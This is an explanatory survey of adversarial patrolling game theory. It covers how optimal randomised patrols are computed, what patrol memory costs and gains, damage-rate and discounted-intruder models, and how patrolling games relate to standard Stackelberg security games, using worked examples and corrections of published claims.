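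## How is the best random patrol found, and how much memory does it need?

When no fixed route protects every target, the patroller has to choose her moves at random, and she needs the best table of probabilities for doing so. Basilico and colleagues look for it with mathematical programs, which maximise a quantity subject to constraints on the unknowns. Here the unknowns are the move probabilities *p<sub>ij</sub>*, and the constraints keep the table valid and relate it to the capture probabilities through the recursion for first visits.

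If both players agree on the value of each target, one program is enough. It maximises a number *u* that must not exceed the patroller's average payoff from any attack, whichever target the intruder picks and wherever she is when he enters. The solution is the table that gives her the highest worst-case average payoff.

If the players' values differ, Basilico and colleagues first check whether any table meets the deterrence condition. If none does, they solve a separate program for each pairing of a target with a patroller position. Each program maximises the patroller's payoff from that attack, with constraints that make it the intruder's preferred attack. The patroller then uses the table from the program with the highest payoff.

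On the line A–X–B with windows of four turns, the only unknown is the probability *p* of turning towards A at X. An attack on A succeeds with probability (1 − *p*)² and one on B with probability *p*². A is again worth 3 to the patroller and 5 to the intruder, while B is worth 2 to her and 1 to him. If the penalty is 1, any *p* from about 0.60 to 0.70 deters him from attacking.

If the penalty is only 0.1, no value of *p* protects both targets, because A needs a *p* of at least 0.86 and B needs one of at most 0.30. There are six programs to solve, but they have only two different answers because her position makes no difference on this line. For the intruder to prefer A, *p* can be at most 0.68, and she keeps 4.70 on average. For him to prefer B, *p* must be at least 0.68, and she keeps 4.07. She therefore chooses 0.68 and lets him attack A. Although she values A more than B, she does better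 this way because she catches him at A nine times in ten.

### Why an ordinary solver can miss the best patrol

The recursion multiplies the probability that the patroller has reached a vertex by the probability of her next move from there. Both are unknown, so the constraints are nonlinear, and the fast, reliable methods for linear programs do not apply.

The three-room museum shows the difficulty when a theft takes three turns. A guard who always walks clockwise catches every thief, as does one who always walks anticlockwise. Averaging their two tables gives a guard who tosses a coin each turn to choose her direction, and she misses a quarter of the thieves who enter the room she is leaving. In a linear program, a point halfway between two best solutions is also a best solution. Here it is worse than both, so a solver that improves its table in small steps can get stuck on a mediocre patrol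 when reaching a better one would mean passing through worse ones first.

Basilico and colleagues used SNOPT, a general-purpose solver that guarantees only a local optimum on problems of this kind. The patrols they call optimal are therefore the best the solver found, and better ones may exist. A patrol that deters the intruder may also exist even when the solver finds none.

### Shrinking the game

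Without simplification, the programs could solve open perimeters of at most about 40 vertices within an hour. Basilico and colleagues therefore remove whatever neither player has a reason to use.

If a target is at one end of a line, the intruder does best to attack it when the patroller is at the other end, because she then has to pass every vertex in between to reach it. The program can therefore ignore attacks that start when she is closer. With 200 vertices, half of them targets, this kind of reasoning cut the number of possible attacks from 20,000 to about 12. It helps less on a closed perimeter, which has no far end and lets the patroller approach a target from either side. On average, the program could ignore about 41% of the attacks on closed perimeters, compared with 95% on open ones.

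The second simplification merges a stretch of vertices into one long edge. The table then has fewer entries, but a patroller who starts along the edge has to walk to its end, and an intruder who sees her set off knows where she will be for several turns. Basilico and colleagues give conditions meant to ensure that this leaves her no worse off. These conditions let them remove about 70% of the vertices on open perimeters and none on closed ones. A rougher version requires only that she can still reach every target in time from anywhere, and it removed about half the vertices on closed perimeters. Removing a vertex with four or more neighbours doesn't help, because it adds more edges than it removes.

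The largest sites they solved with equal values were:

| Site | Without rough merging | With rough merging |
|---|---|---|
| Open perimeter | 200 vertices, 100 targets | not needed |
| Closed perimeter | 44 vertices, 13 targets | 84 vertices, 25 targets |
| Other layouts, mostly real floor plans | 75 vertices, 8 targets | 166 vertices, 17 targets |

The paper's introduction gives 15 and 30 targets for the last row, but its tables of results stop at about half those numbers. The largest floor plan took a little over three hours to solve on a computer with 4 GB of memory. Solving for unequal values takes much longer, because every remaining attack needs its own program. For a site with 166 vertices and 8 targets, 79 attacks remained, and the time rose from about ten minutes to nearly fourteen hours.

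One of the deletions can make the best memoryless patrol worse. Basilico and colleagues remove every vertex that is not on a shortest path between two targets, arguing that visiting it only wastes time, but a detour can spare the patroller from having to remember her direction. Suppose targets A and B are connected through X and also by a longer passage through Y and Z, and both have windows of five turns. The circuit A, X, B, Z, Y takes five turns, so she catches every intruder without remembering where she came from. If Y and Z are removed, the best memoryless patrol on the remaining line catches only three in four intruders.

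In this example, the program would first search for a fixed route and find the walk back and forth through X. But suppose X also leads to a third target that is worth almost nothing and whose window is too short for any patroller to protect it. The search then fails, the program moves on to the reduced map, and the patroller loses far more than the third target is worth.

### Patrols that abandon a target

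Sometimes one patroller can't guard the whole site and does best to leave part of it unguarded. The programs can then give wrong results, because they count attacks from every patroller position, including those she never visits.

Suppose four vertices form a line A–X–Y–B. A is worth 10 to both players, B is worth 1, and the window at A is two turns. The patroller can stay at A indefinitely, and she should do so and give up B, which leaves her with 10. But the program also counts an attack on A that begins while she is at B, three moves away. No table can stop that attack, so every table has the same worst case, in which she keeps only 1. The program therefore gives staying at A no higher a value than any other table, although a patroller who stays there never gives the intruder this opportunity.

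Basilico and colleagues call a solution inconsistent if the intruder's best response is to wait for the patroller to reach a vertex that she eventually stops visiting. When a solution is inconsistent, they drop a target from the map, treat it as a place the intruder can always rob, and solve the game again. They repeat this until the solutions are consistent, then keep the best one. In the example, dropping B gives the right answer.

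They claim that this procedure always finds the best patrol, but the example shows that it may never start. Every table ties, so the solver could equally return a patrol that wanders up and down the whole line. That solution is consistent because the patroller keeps coming back to B, so the procedure would accept it and leave her with 1 instead of 10. The tests on floor plans produced no inconsistent solutions, but Basilico and colleagues had made every window long enough for the patroller to reach the target from anywhere on the map, which rules out cases like this one.

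### What does forgetting cost?

Even a perfect solver can find only the best patrol in the class it searches. For example, on a line of *n* vertices with equally valuable targets at the two ends and windows of 2(*n* − 1) turns, a patroller who walks back and forth catches every intruder, because her round trip takes exactly 2(*n* − 1) turns. To do this, she has to remember which way she is going.

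A memoryless patroller who tosses a fair coin at every inner vertex keeps undoing her own progress. An intruder waits until she is at one end and attacks the other:

| Vertices | Window | Capture probability with the coin | Share of total value she keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 | 0.75 | 88% |
| 5 | 8 | 0.36 | 68% |
| 10 | 18 | 0.06 | 53% |
| 20 | 38 | 0.003 | 50% |

Favouring one direction would help her at one end and hurt her at the other. Basilico and colleagues state that the capture probability also tends to zero under the best memoryless patrol as the line gets longer. In the limit, she keeps one target out of two, while a patroller with memory keeps both. The ratio of the two payoffs, which they call the efficiency of the memoryless patrol, therefore tends to 1/2.

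(For a window of *d*, the paper prints a line of 2*d* − 2 vertices. That can't be right, because the ends would be 2*d* − 3 moves apart and nobody could protect both once *d* is more than 3. It is the window that has to be 2(*n* − 1).)

Efficiency should not fall below 1/2. With a single attack, the patroller can lose more than half the total value only if one target is worth more than half. In that case, she could guard only that target and keep more than half. This assumes she can guard it permanently, by staying there or returning within its window.

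### Do the payoffs flatter a memoryless patrol?

In tests, memoryless patrols did far better than this bound. Basilico and colleagues used maps of 40 to 75 vertices, set the windows to the shortest that still allowed a fixed route to stop every attack, and made sure that this route required memory. The memoryless patrols kept about 99% or more of the total value without rough merging, and about 85% or more with it.

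But these percentages count every target the patroller keeps, and the intruder can take only one. With 15 equally valuable targets, a patroller who never patrolled would still keep 14, or 93%. A score in the nineties may therefore be a poor measure of her chance of catching the intruder.

If all *k* targets are equally valuable and the patroller keeps a share *e* of the total value, her capture probability is 1 − *k*(1 − *e*). On the 40-vertex maps with eight targets, rough merging gave a share of 97%, which means catching about three intruders in four. The lowest share, 84.8%, came from maps with two or three targets and gives a capture probability between 0.54 and 0.70. These conversions are approximate because the targets in the tests had random values.

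The results without rough merging are more convincing. On the largest maps, with 15 targets, a share of 99.9% still means catching 98 or 99 of every 100 intruders. The scoring method can't explain such high figures, so these maps must have suited a memoryless patroller much better than a long line does. It partly explains why scores rose with the number of targets, since each target then made up less of the total.

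### Is memory useless when every room is connected?

In the 2012 paper, Basilico and colleagues say that on a complete graph, where every vertex has an edge to every other, the patroller needs no memory, meaning that she can use the same probabilities whichever vertex she is at.

Two adjacent rooms are a counterexample. If a theft takes two turns, a guard who alternates between the rooms catches every thief. A guard who picks a room by coin toss each turn has a 1/4 chance of being away from the thief's room for both turns, so she catches only three in four thieves. Alternating is still memoryless in the usual sense, but the guard has to know which room she is in.

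With three rooms, even that is not enough. The museum guard who chose each room with equal probability caught a thief who needed two turns with probability 5/9 (about 0.56). *Strategy Synthesis in Adversarial Patrolling Games* gives a better patrol, in which her choice depends on whether the turn is odd or even. On even turns she goes to the first room with probability *q* and otherwise to the third. On odd turns she goes to the second room with probability *q* and otherwise to the third.

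Any two turns in a row include one odd and one even turn, so she visits the first and second rooms with probability *q* each. She misses the third only if she chooses against it on both turns, so she visits it with probability 1 − *q*². The three probabilities are equal when *q* = (√5 − 1)/2, or about 0.62, and no patrol can guarantee more. The guard only has to remember whether the turn is odd or even, because she can't work this out from her location when she is in the third room.

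In some games, a patroller cannot patrol optimally by remembering only a fixed number of the last rooms she visited, however large that number is. *Strategy Synthesis in Adversarial Patrolling Games* proves this with an example of five rooms, all connected, two with windows of two turns and three with windows of three. The example disproves the claim, made by Basilico and colleagues in 2009 and 2012, that some finite number of past rooms is always enough.

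The best patrol there takes the two rooms in rotation and the three rooms in a separate rotation. Each turn, the patroller tosses a fair coin to decide which rotation to follow, and goes to the room that is due. Both rotations advance every turn, so every room comes due once within its window, and she catches the intruder with probability 1/2 wherever he attacks. Choosing evenly among all five rooms would give only 9/25. To follow the best patrol, she needs to know the turn number, counted up to six and then from the start again. She can't always work this out from a fixed number of past visits, because the coin may pick the pair of rooms many times in a row, and those visits don't show which of the other three rooms is due.

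### A small stored number

A finite-memory patrol can keep such a count in its stored number. The patroller's vertex and the stored number together make up her state, and each move may change both. On the line A–X–B, she needs only two values at X to walk back and forth, one for "go to A next" and one for "go to B next". *Strategy Synthesis in Adversarial Patrolling Games* proves that finite-memory patrols can come as close as desired to the best patrol on any graph, although finding one may take exponential time.

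Storing a number also takes less space than storing the route. On a complete graph with 40 vertices, a patroller who chooses her next move based only on her current vertex needs a table of 1,600 probabilities, while one who also considers the previous vertex needs 64,000. *Regstar* notes that the 2012 experiments used only memoryless patrols because adding memory required too much computation, and that the gap in protection between the two kinds of patrol can be as large as 100%.

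Someone still has to choose how many memory values to allow at each vertex. Too few rule out the best patrol, and too many slow the search. Even the star with three targets needed different amounts of memory for different detection windows. Kůr and colleagues devised a method that sets these numbers automatically.

The method starts with a patrol that has no memory and uses an existing program to improve its probabilities until the program can't improve them further. For each attack that does nearly as much damage as the worst one, the method then works out which probabilities at each state should rise and which should fall to reduce the damage. If two attacks require opposite changes at the same state, no single set of probabilities there can reduce the damage from both, so the method splits the state into copies, one for each pattern of changes. It then runs the program again and repeats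 the process as long as the patrol keeps improving.

On A–X–B, guarding against an attack on A requires turning towards A more often, while guarding against an attack on B requires the opposite. X therefore gets two copies, the number needed to walk back and forth.

Kůr and colleagues tested the automatic method on more than 50 graphs, with 200 runs of up to three minutes for each setting and at most 300 states. They compared it with giving every vertex the same amount of memory and with giving each vertex as many values as it has outgoing edges. In a two-floor office building, four values per vertex would have been enough for perfect protection, but the program didn't find a perfect patrol within the time limit when every vertex had equal memory. It did find one with the automatic method and with memory based on edge counts. On a star that needed more memory than it had edges, only the automatic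 method reached perfect protection consistently. On random maps of open terrain, extra memory didn't help, and basing memory on edge counts produced so many states that the program found poor patrols.

Counting edges worked better than the automatic method at large airports, in a version of the game where harm grows with time. On a larger star, the automatic method found the perfect patrol only when each round started from the previous round's probabilities instead of random ones. A fixed route stops every attack in the offices and stars, so a search for fixed routes might have solved them directly. These cases show that the method can find a good patrol when one is known to exist, but they are weaker evidence of how well it works at sites where the patroller has to randomise.

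### Memory the intruder cannot see

John and colleagues add memory in much the same way, by making copies of vertices, but they assume that the intruder can't tell the copies apart. They call the result a lifted Markov chain. They first find a good memoryless patrol, then choose probabilities for the copies so that the patroller still visits each vertex, and on average makes each move from it, as often as before. They proved that if every edge takes one turn, the best lifted patrol is never worse than the original, because giving every copy the same behaviour reproduces the original patrol.

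Memory helps most where a memoryless patroller keeps doubling back. John and colleagues measured how many moves she needs on average to reach a randomly chosen place, with the choice weighted towards the places she visits most often. On a line of 20 vertices, their formulas give about 122 moves for a memoryless patroller and 13 for one who remembers her direction. The first number grows with the square of the line's length, while the second grows in proportion to the length.

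They also tried the method on two real sites, with three times as many states as vertices:

| Site | Attack time | Memoryless | Lifted |
|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco, 12 police locations, all connected | 13 minutes | 17.3% | 18.1% |
| The same, without links over 4 minutes | 13 minutes | 7.3% | 9.4% |
| University of Coimbra building, 18 locations | 159 seconds | 6% | 26% |

The percentages are the lowest capture probabilities. Memory hardly matters when the patroller can move directly between any two places, but it more than quadruples her chance of capturing the attacker in a building with few connections. Tests on random graphs with ten vertices showed the same trend.

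The Coimbra result also shows that a payoff based on preserved targets can make two patrols look almost equal even when one catches far more intruders. If the 18 locations were equally valuable, the patroller would keep an average of 17.06 of them without memory and 17.26 with it. The memoryless patrol would have an efficiency of about 99% relative to the lifted patrol, although it catches fewer than a quarter as many intruders.

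Part of the gain may come from assuming that the intruder never notices where the patroller came from. He knows her location, but the capture probability averages over the copies she might be in. Suppose she walks back and forth on the line A–X–B and he needs one turn at A. If he sees her at X and knows nothing else, she seems equally likely to go either way, so he expects her to catch him half the time. If he also saw her leave A a turn earlier, he knows she is going to B and he is safe. Kůr and colleagues instead let the intruder observe the stored number as well as the vertex.

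John and colleagues present the hidden copies as a form of deception. An intruder who records the patrol and assumes that it is memoryless will estimate the original table, however long he watches. In Coimbra, he would expect her to catch him 6% of the time at the weakest point, but the true figure is 26%. The deception fails against anyone who notices that she seldom turns back. John and colleagues leave it to future work to determine how such an intruder should respond.

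## What if the harm grows while the attack lasts?

A fire, a leaking fuel tank and a poacher's snare all keep doing damage until somebody finds them, so an all-or-nothing payoff does not suit them. *Minimizing Expected Intrusion Detection Time in Adversarial Patrolling* (Klaška, Musil and colleagues, 2022) replaces the detection window with a damage rate for each target. If an attack on target *t* does α(*t*) damage per turn and the patroller finds it after *l* turns, she loses α(*t*) × *l*. The intruder chooses which target to attack, and when, to maximize her average loss.

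The expected time to discovery depends on the capture probabilities for all possible windows. If *P<sub>w</sub>* is the capture probability for a window of *w* turns, then the attack is still undiscovered after *w* turns with probability 1 − *P<sub>w</sub>*, and the expected time to discovery is

Σ<sub>*w* ≥ 0</sub> (1 − *P<sub>w</sub>*).

### Two patrols that become equally good

Suppose again that the intruder on the line A–X–B sees the patroller's position but not her next move. On the fixed route, she returns to each end four turns after leaving it, so she takes at most four turns to discover an attack.

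Suppose she tosses a coin whenever she is at X, and let *E* be the expected time to reach A from there. Half the time she reaches A on her next move. Otherwise she goes to B and back, which takes two moves, and tosses again. So *E* = 1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × (2 + *E*), which gives *E* = 3. She needs one more move to get to X from either end, so the worst expected time is again 4.

| | Fixed route | Coin at X |
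|---|---|---|
| Capture probability, window 2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Capture probability, window 4 | 1 | 3/4 |
| Worst expected time to discovery | 4 | 4 |

No patrol on this line can do better than 4. The patroller is at an end only every other turn, so on average she visits at least one of the ends no more than once every four turns. The intruder can attack that end as she leaves.

The two patrols tie only because every turn of the attack does the same damage. With the coin, she finds half of all fires after two turns, but one in eight burns for at least eight. If a fire spreads, doing 1 unit of damage on its first turn, 2 on its second, and so on, the fixed route allows 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 = 10 units of damage, while the coin allows 14 on average. If the target is a fuel tank that leaks 1 unit per turn and is empty after four turns, the fixed route still loses 4 units, but the coin loses only 3 on average.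 Klaška and colleagues designed their search program to weigh the expected damage against the risk of an unusually long delay, which would matter for the fire.

Without a limit on the damage, the patroller can never give up a target, because an attack she never finds does infinite damage. That assumption is hard to defend for a small tank. Kůr and colleagues suggest limiting the damage, though their reason is that it might help their program find good patrols.

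When the damage rates differ, the patroller should bias her coin towards the site where damage grows faster. Suppose an attack does 1 unit of damage per turn at A and 2 at B. The fixed route leaves B unvisited for four turns, so an attack there can do 8 units of damage. A memoryless patroller who turns towards B two times in three reduces the expected damage to 6. But if the intruder also sees her next move, he can wait to attack B until she turns away from it, and the expected damage under the best memoryless patrol is then 7.7.

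Klaška and colleagues show that the patroller can bring this back down to 6 with a little memory. After visiting A, she always goes to B, and after visiting B, she tosses a fair coin to choose between A and B. If the intruder attacks B as she leaves, she returns after two turns half the time and after four turns otherwise, so the expected damage is 3 × 2 = 6. No patrol does better, because even the best division of her visits brings her to B every three turns and to A every six on average.

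Klaška and colleagues reject minimising the average gap between visits, because a patrol with a short average gap can still leave a room unvisited for a long time. In their example, one guard alternates between two adjacent rooms, so she returns to each every two turns. Another guard changes rooms with probability 0.01 each turn and otherwise stays where she is. Her average gap is also two turns, because nearly all her returns come one turn after the last visit. But once she changes rooms, she stays away from the old one for 100 turns on average.

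### An intruder who decides when to leave

*Patrol Security Game*, which first appeared in a shorter version in 2019, lets the intruder choose where and when to attack and how long to stay, so he can leave before anyone finds him, as a poacher can. On the *t*-th turn of an attack on target *j*, he collects a utility *h<sub>j</sub>*(*t*). If the patroller finds him, he keeps what he has collected, including that turn's utility, but he has to stop and incurs a penalty *M*.

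Let *F<sub>t</sub>*(*i*, *j*) be the probability that a patroller who starts at *i* first reaches *j* on move *t*. If the intruder attacks *j* when she is at *i* and plans to stay for *T* turns, his average payoff is

*Z* = Σ<sub>*t* = 1…*T*</sub> [*h<sub>j</sub>*(*t*) Σ<sub>*k* ≥ *t*</sub> *F<sub>k</sub>*(*i*, *j*) − *M F<sub>t</sub>*(*i*, *j*)].

The inner sum is the probability that she has not found him before turn *t*, so the first term is his expected gain on that turn. The second term is his expected penalty.

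If *M* = 0, the attacker loses nothing by staying, so he stays until the patroller finds him. If the utility is also a constant *h<sub>j</sub>*, he collects *h<sub>j</sub>* times the expected hitting time, which is the average number of turns she takes to get from *i* to *j*. He picks the *i* and *j* with the largest product, and she tries to minimize that product. *Patrol Security Game* describes finding the best memoryless patrol for this purpose as an open problem.

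With a penalty, he has to weigh another turn's gain against the risk of capture. On the line A–X–B, with a utility of 1 per turn at each end, his best attack begins as the patroller leaves his target:

| Penalty *M* | Fixed route: he stays | Payoff | Coin at X: he stays | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | until found | 4 | until found | 4 |
| 2 | 3 turns | 3 | until found | 2 |
| 4 | 3 turns | 3 | 1 turn | 1 |

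If the patroller follows the fixed route, the attacker knows he has three safe turns and can leave just before she returns, so a higher penalty makes no difference. If she uses the coin, only the first turn is safe, and a second isn't worth the risk once the penalty exceeds 3.

But no penalty will keep him away, because that first turn carries no risk. If an intruder can leave whenever he likes, the patroller can deter him only if even the shortest worthwhile attack is too risky. The museum guard who chooses at random, with equal probability, among three connected rooms can deter a thief this way, because she has a 1/3 chance of entering any given room on the next turn. A thief who gains 1 per turn stays out if the penalty is at least 3.

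*Patrol Security Game* concludes that high penalties favour random patrols, so it tries to combine short absences with a high entropy rate, a measure of how hard each next stop is to predict. Entropy is only a rough guide here, because a small chance of an early return can be enough to deter the attacker. If the penalty is above 19, a patroller on the line who turns towards A only one time in ten does as well as one who tosses a fair coin, although her moves are much easier to predict.

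*Patrol Security Game* makes a mistake in its analysis of an intruder who sees nothing. When there is no penalty and utilities are constant, it gives his payoff as the highest utility times the Kemeny constant, which is the expected time to reach a destination drawn at random, with more frequently visited places more likely to be drawn. On the line with the coin, the constant is 2.5. But if an attack begins at a random moment, the patroller takes 3.5 turns on average to reach A and only 1.5 to reach X. If all three places are worth 1 per turn, the intruder attacks an end and gets 3.5, not 2.5.

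The fixed route reduces this to 2.5, so the two patrols no longer tie when the patroller is hidden. An attack at a random moment is more likely to fall in a long gap between visits than in a short one, and the coin produces some very long gaps.

### Tests on random sites and crime data

*Patrol Security Game* compares four new ways of generating patrols. The first follows a short tour but skips each stop with a set probability. The second builds tours from randomly chosen trees, favouring short links. The third tracks how much an intruder could have collected at each site since the last visit and tends to choose moves that keep the largest amount low. The fourth is a neural network trained to produce tours that are both short and varied.

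The tests used 30 sites placed at random in a square and compared the new methods with two existing kinds of Markov chain, one with the smallest Kemeny constant and one with the highest entropy. With constant utilities, the chain with the smallest Kemeny constant did about as well as the new methods unless the intruder could see the patroller everywhere. When the utility grew with time, the new methods usually did much better. In one case with linear growth, the intruder's payoff was about 4 against the chain with the smallest Kemeny constant and 0.25 against the neural network's patrol, relative to what he could get against a standard fixed tour.

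None of the new methods was best in every case. The one that tracked accumulated utilities did best against a watchful intruder when penalties were high, but it was the weakest of the four at larger sites. The comparison somewhat favours the new methods, because each produced eight to ten patrols with different amounts of randomness.

A more realistic simulation used the 77 neighbourhoods of Denver, with the intruder's potential gain in each one based on recorded crimes. The new methods again generally did better than the existing chains. However, the intruder's behaviour still came from the model rather than the crime records, so the test doesn't show how real offenders would respond to these patrols.

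### Intruders who would rather not wait

Delay before an attack can matter too. In the 2012 patrolling security game, the intruder will wait forever for the right moment. Vorobeychik and Singh (2012), in *Computing Stackelberg Equilibria in Discounted Stochastic Games (Corrected Version)*, object that few attackers are indifferent between now and the distant future. Vorobeychik, An and Tambe (2012), in *Adversarial Patrolling Games*, therefore multiply a payoff received *t* turns from now by δ<sup>*t*</sup>, where the discount factor δ is between 0 and 1 and is lower for a less patient intruder.

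Let *R<sub>i</sub>* be the average payoff from his best immediate attack when the patroller is at *i*, and *v<sub>i</sub>* the value to him of seeing her there. Then

*v<sub>i</sub>* = max(*R<sub>i</sub>*, δ Σ<sub>*j*</sub> *p<sub>ij</sub>v<sub>j</sub>*).

The second term is the value of waiting one more turn.

Suppose the patroller starts at X on the line A–X–B and tosses a coin to choose which end to visit. Each end is worth 1, there is no penalty and an attack takes one turn. If the intruder attacks immediately, he gets 1/2 on average. If he waits one turn, he will see her at one end and can safely rob the other, which is worth δ to him now. He therefore waits only if δ is above 1/2.

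The patroller can exploit the attacker's impatience by making him wait longer for that moment. Suppose δ = 0.9 and she can pause at X. If she always leaves at once, he waits and gets 0.9. If she stays at X with probability 0.58 each turn, his payoff from attacking immediately rises and his payoff from waiting falls, so he gets only 0.79 either way.

A follow-up by Vorobeychik, An and colleagues, *Computing Solutions in Infinite-Horizon Discounted Adversarial Patrolling Games*, applies the same reasoning to a patrol boat in New York Harbor that cannot sail directly between the two most valuable targets. If the intruder has endless patience, every patrol is equally bad, so a planner who assumes this might as well leave the boat at its base. If the intruder's discount factor is actually 1/2, leaving the boat there gives him a payoff of 1, while sending it to each of the two targets with equal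 probability would give him 1/2. The planner's mistake at most doubles the intruder's payoff, however valuable the targets are. Vorobeychik and colleagues say that the error can be arbitrarily large, but in their example this is true only because they can raise the targets' values.

The patroller may also be impatient, meaning she prefers a later loss to an earlier one. Vorobeychik and colleagues use this to show that she may need memory even when an attack takes one turn. In their example, her discount factor is 0.1 and the intruder's is 0.9. Two connected rooms, A and B, are worth 1 each, and a third, C, is worth nothing and has no way out. If she enters C, she can no longer protect anything, but the chance that she will enter it gives the intruder a reason to wait.

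Suppose she chooses between A and B by coin toss for six turns and then enters C. Waiting for a certain success is worth 0.9<sup>6</sup> = 0.53 to him, more than the 0.5 he would get from attacking immediately. Her discounted loss is only 0.1<sup>6</sup>, or one millionth. A memoryless patroller cannot count to six, so she risks entering C too soon. Vorobeychik and colleagues calculate that she must lose at least 0.08. That figure is too high, because if she enters C with probability 0.2 each turn, he still waits and she loses about 0.02. Their conclusion is still right, since no memoryless patrol brings her loss close to one millionth.

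For longer attacks, the 2012 program can overstate the chance of capture because it adds up the chances of a visit on each turn. The later version avoids this by counting only first visits. It also gives the attacker the prize at the end of the attack, so discounting makes slow attacks less attractive.

Vorobeychik and colleagues tested the later version on sites with ten targets and attacks lasting three turns. When the patroller's choice depended only on her current position, the intruder's average payoff was 0.52. It fell to 0.48 when her choice also depended on one earlier position, and to 0.47 when it depended on two, but the computing time rose from 0.3 seconds to 7 seconds and then to 22 minutes.

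### When searching takes time

A hidden listening device also does harm until a patroller finds it, which may take her a while even once she is in the room. Mellor and colleagues let her decide how long to search each location before moving on. While she searches location *i*, she finds an attack there at a rate λ<sub>*i*</sub>, so she needs 1/λ<sub>*i*</sub> units of search time on average. The attacker knows her schedule but not where she is in it, and she tries to minimise the expected time to discovery at the location where it is longest.

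If travel takes no time, she should continuously divide her attention among all the locations in proportion to 1/λ<sub>*i*</sub>. The expected time to find an attack is then the sum of 1/λ<sub>*i*</sub> over all the locations, wherever the attack is. With rates of 1, 1 and 2, she gives the three locations 40%, 40% and 20% of her attention and finds an attack after 2.5 time units on average.

When travel takes time, short searches mean that she spends too much of her time on the road, and long ones leave the other locations alone for too long. Suppose she visits every location once per round. For a location with detection rate λ that she searches for time *x* and then leaves for time *y*, the expected time to discovery is

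1/λ + *y*/(*x* + *y*) × [1/λ − *y*/2 + *y*/(1 − *e*<sup>−λ*x*</sup>)].

The first term is the time she spends searching there while the attack is under way, and the rest is the time she spends elsewhere. For three locations one time unit apart, all with λ = 1, the best search lasts 2.23 units and the expected time to discovery is 5.33, compared with 3 if travel took no time. If the attacker could see her leave and attack at that moment, she would take 9.36 units on average to find him with the same schedule.

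Mellor and colleagues compare this simple cycle with a sweep, in which she goes back and forth along a line and searches on both legs. They prove that the best sweep beats the best simple cycle on any line of three or more locations. On a simple cycle, she passes the middle locations on her way back without searching them. On a sweep, she splits the search of each middle location between the two legs, so she finds attacks there sooner. She can use this advantage to shorten the round and protect the ends better.

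With all detection rates equal to 1, the expected times to discovery were:

| Layout | Best simple cycle | Best sweep | Another pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triangle with sides of 1 | 5.33 | 5.66 | – |
| Line with gaps of 1 and 1 | 5.93 | 5.66 | – |
| Line with gaps of 10 and 0.1 | 14.67 | 14.08 | 14.01 |
| Triangle with sides of 10, 10 and 1 | 15.08 | 14.88 | 14.83 |
| Ring of four, in two distant pairs | 21.37 | – | 16.53 |

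The other pattern revisits locations that are close together. With one distant location, the patroller visits it once and then goes through the other two twice before returning, which barely improves on the sweep. On the ring with two distant pairs, going through each pair twice before making the long journey cuts the expected time by almost a quarter compared with the simple cycle.

These examples have only three or four locations, and the best patrol for a general layout is still unknown. Mellor and colleagues also treat a day's delay as equally harmful everywhere, and leave unequal weights, like the damage rates Klaška and colleagues use, to later work.

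## How do patrolling games differ from other security games?

Most security games do not model geography or time. In the standard model, described in *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games*, a defender has a few resources, such as police units, and more targets than she can protect. She randomly assigns each resource to a target, or to a group of targets called a schedule. The attacker knows the probabilities but not the actual assignment, and picks one target. The game ends after each side has made this single decision.

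The defender's strategy matters only through the coverage probability of each target, the chance that a resource is there. Each target has four payoffs, one for each player when it is covered and one for each when it is not. An attack on a target with coverage probability *c* gives each player an expected payoff of *c* times their covered payoff plus (1 − *c*) times their uncovered payoff. The model assumes that covering a target helps the defender and hurts the attacker if it is attacked.

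Suppose one police unit has to protect two airport terminals:

| | Terminal 1 | Terminal 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Defender, if covered | 0 | 0 |
| Defender, if uncovered | −5 | −1 |
| Attacker, if covered | −1 | −1 |
| Attacker, if uncovered | 5 | 2 |

If the unit goes to Terminal 1 with probability *c*, the attacker gets 5 − 6*c* on average by attacking there and 3*c* − 1 by attacking Terminal 2. These payoffs are equal at *c* = 2/3, which is also the defender's best choice. Assuming the attacker breaks the tie in her favour, he attacks Terminal 2 and she loses 2/3 on average. If she covered Terminal 1 any less, he would attack it and she would lose at least 5/3 on average.

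The payoffs of the 2012 patrolling game fit this format, with the penalty as the attacker's covered payoff. The standard game does not let the attacker stay out, but a modeller can add that option as a fictitious target worth nothing to either side.

Police at Los Angeles International Airport used ARMOR, a program based on this model, to place checkpoints on the roads to the terminals and to assign dog teams. The US Federal Air Marshals Service used another, IRIS, to assign marshals to flights. A simple schedule is an outgoing flight and a return flight, since marshals have to come home. Kůr and colleagues also list city guards on the Los Angeles Metro, Coast Guard patrols and wildlife protection in Uganda as applications.

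### When do the two models agree?

Suppose the patroller can reach any target in one turn, or stay where she is. Each turn she visits target *t* with probability *a*, whatever she did before. If the detection window is *d* turns, she misses an attack only by choosing other targets *d* times in a row, so the capture probability is

1 − (1 − *a*)<sup>*d*</sup>.

With a window of one turn, this is *a*, the coverage probability in a standard security game with one resource. The two-room museum was therefore a standard security game, because a theft there took one turn.

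The match holds even if the intruder watches, because nothing he sees helps him predict the next draw. The patroller also gains nothing by changing her probabilities from turn to turn, because a patient intruder would wait for the turn that suited him best. She would do just as well using that turn's probabilities every time.

### What breaks the match?

Coverage probabilities don't fully describe a patrol when moving between targets takes time, even if the detection window is only one turn. In a standard security game with one guard and two equally valuable targets, the guard covers each target with probability 1/2. A patroller on the line A–X–B can also spend about half her time at each end if she rarely walks between them. But when she is at A, she is two moves from B, so an intruder who sees her there can rob B with certainty. His risk depends on her chance of reaching him from her current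 position, which coverage doesn't show because it is an average over time.

Longer detection windows complicate the game even when distance plays no part. Gatti, in *Game Theoretical Insights in Strategic Patrolling*, examined the model by Paruchuri and colleagues in which a guard chooses a whole route of houses and a robber chooses one house. Suppose there are three equally attractive houses and a robbery takes two turns. The guard's best route visits two different houses, chosen at random, so she has a 2/3 chance of catching a robber who starts when she does.

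But the robber can double his chance of success, from 1/3 to 2/3, by waiting one turn. Gatti assumes that the guard draws a new route every two turns. If the robber sees which house she visits first and enters it as she leaves, her second visit will be to a different house. She can then catch him only if her next route begins at the house he is robbing, which has probability 1/3.

Gatti's remedy is for the guard to choose one house at a time, with the same probabilities every turn, so that waiting gains the robber nothing. Gatti also states that she cannot do better than this. The odd–even patrol from *Strategy Synthesis in Adversarial Patrolling Games* shows that she can. The capture probabilities for three houses and a two-turn robbery are:

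| How the guard chooses | Robber cannot see her | Robber watches and waits |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed circuit from a random house | 2/3 | 0 |
| Two different houses at a time | 5/9 | 1/3 |
| One house at a time, all equally likely | 5/9 | 5/9 |
| One house at a time, odd–even rule | 0.62 | 0.62 |

(The unseeing robber in the second row knows when each route begins and starts halfway through one.)

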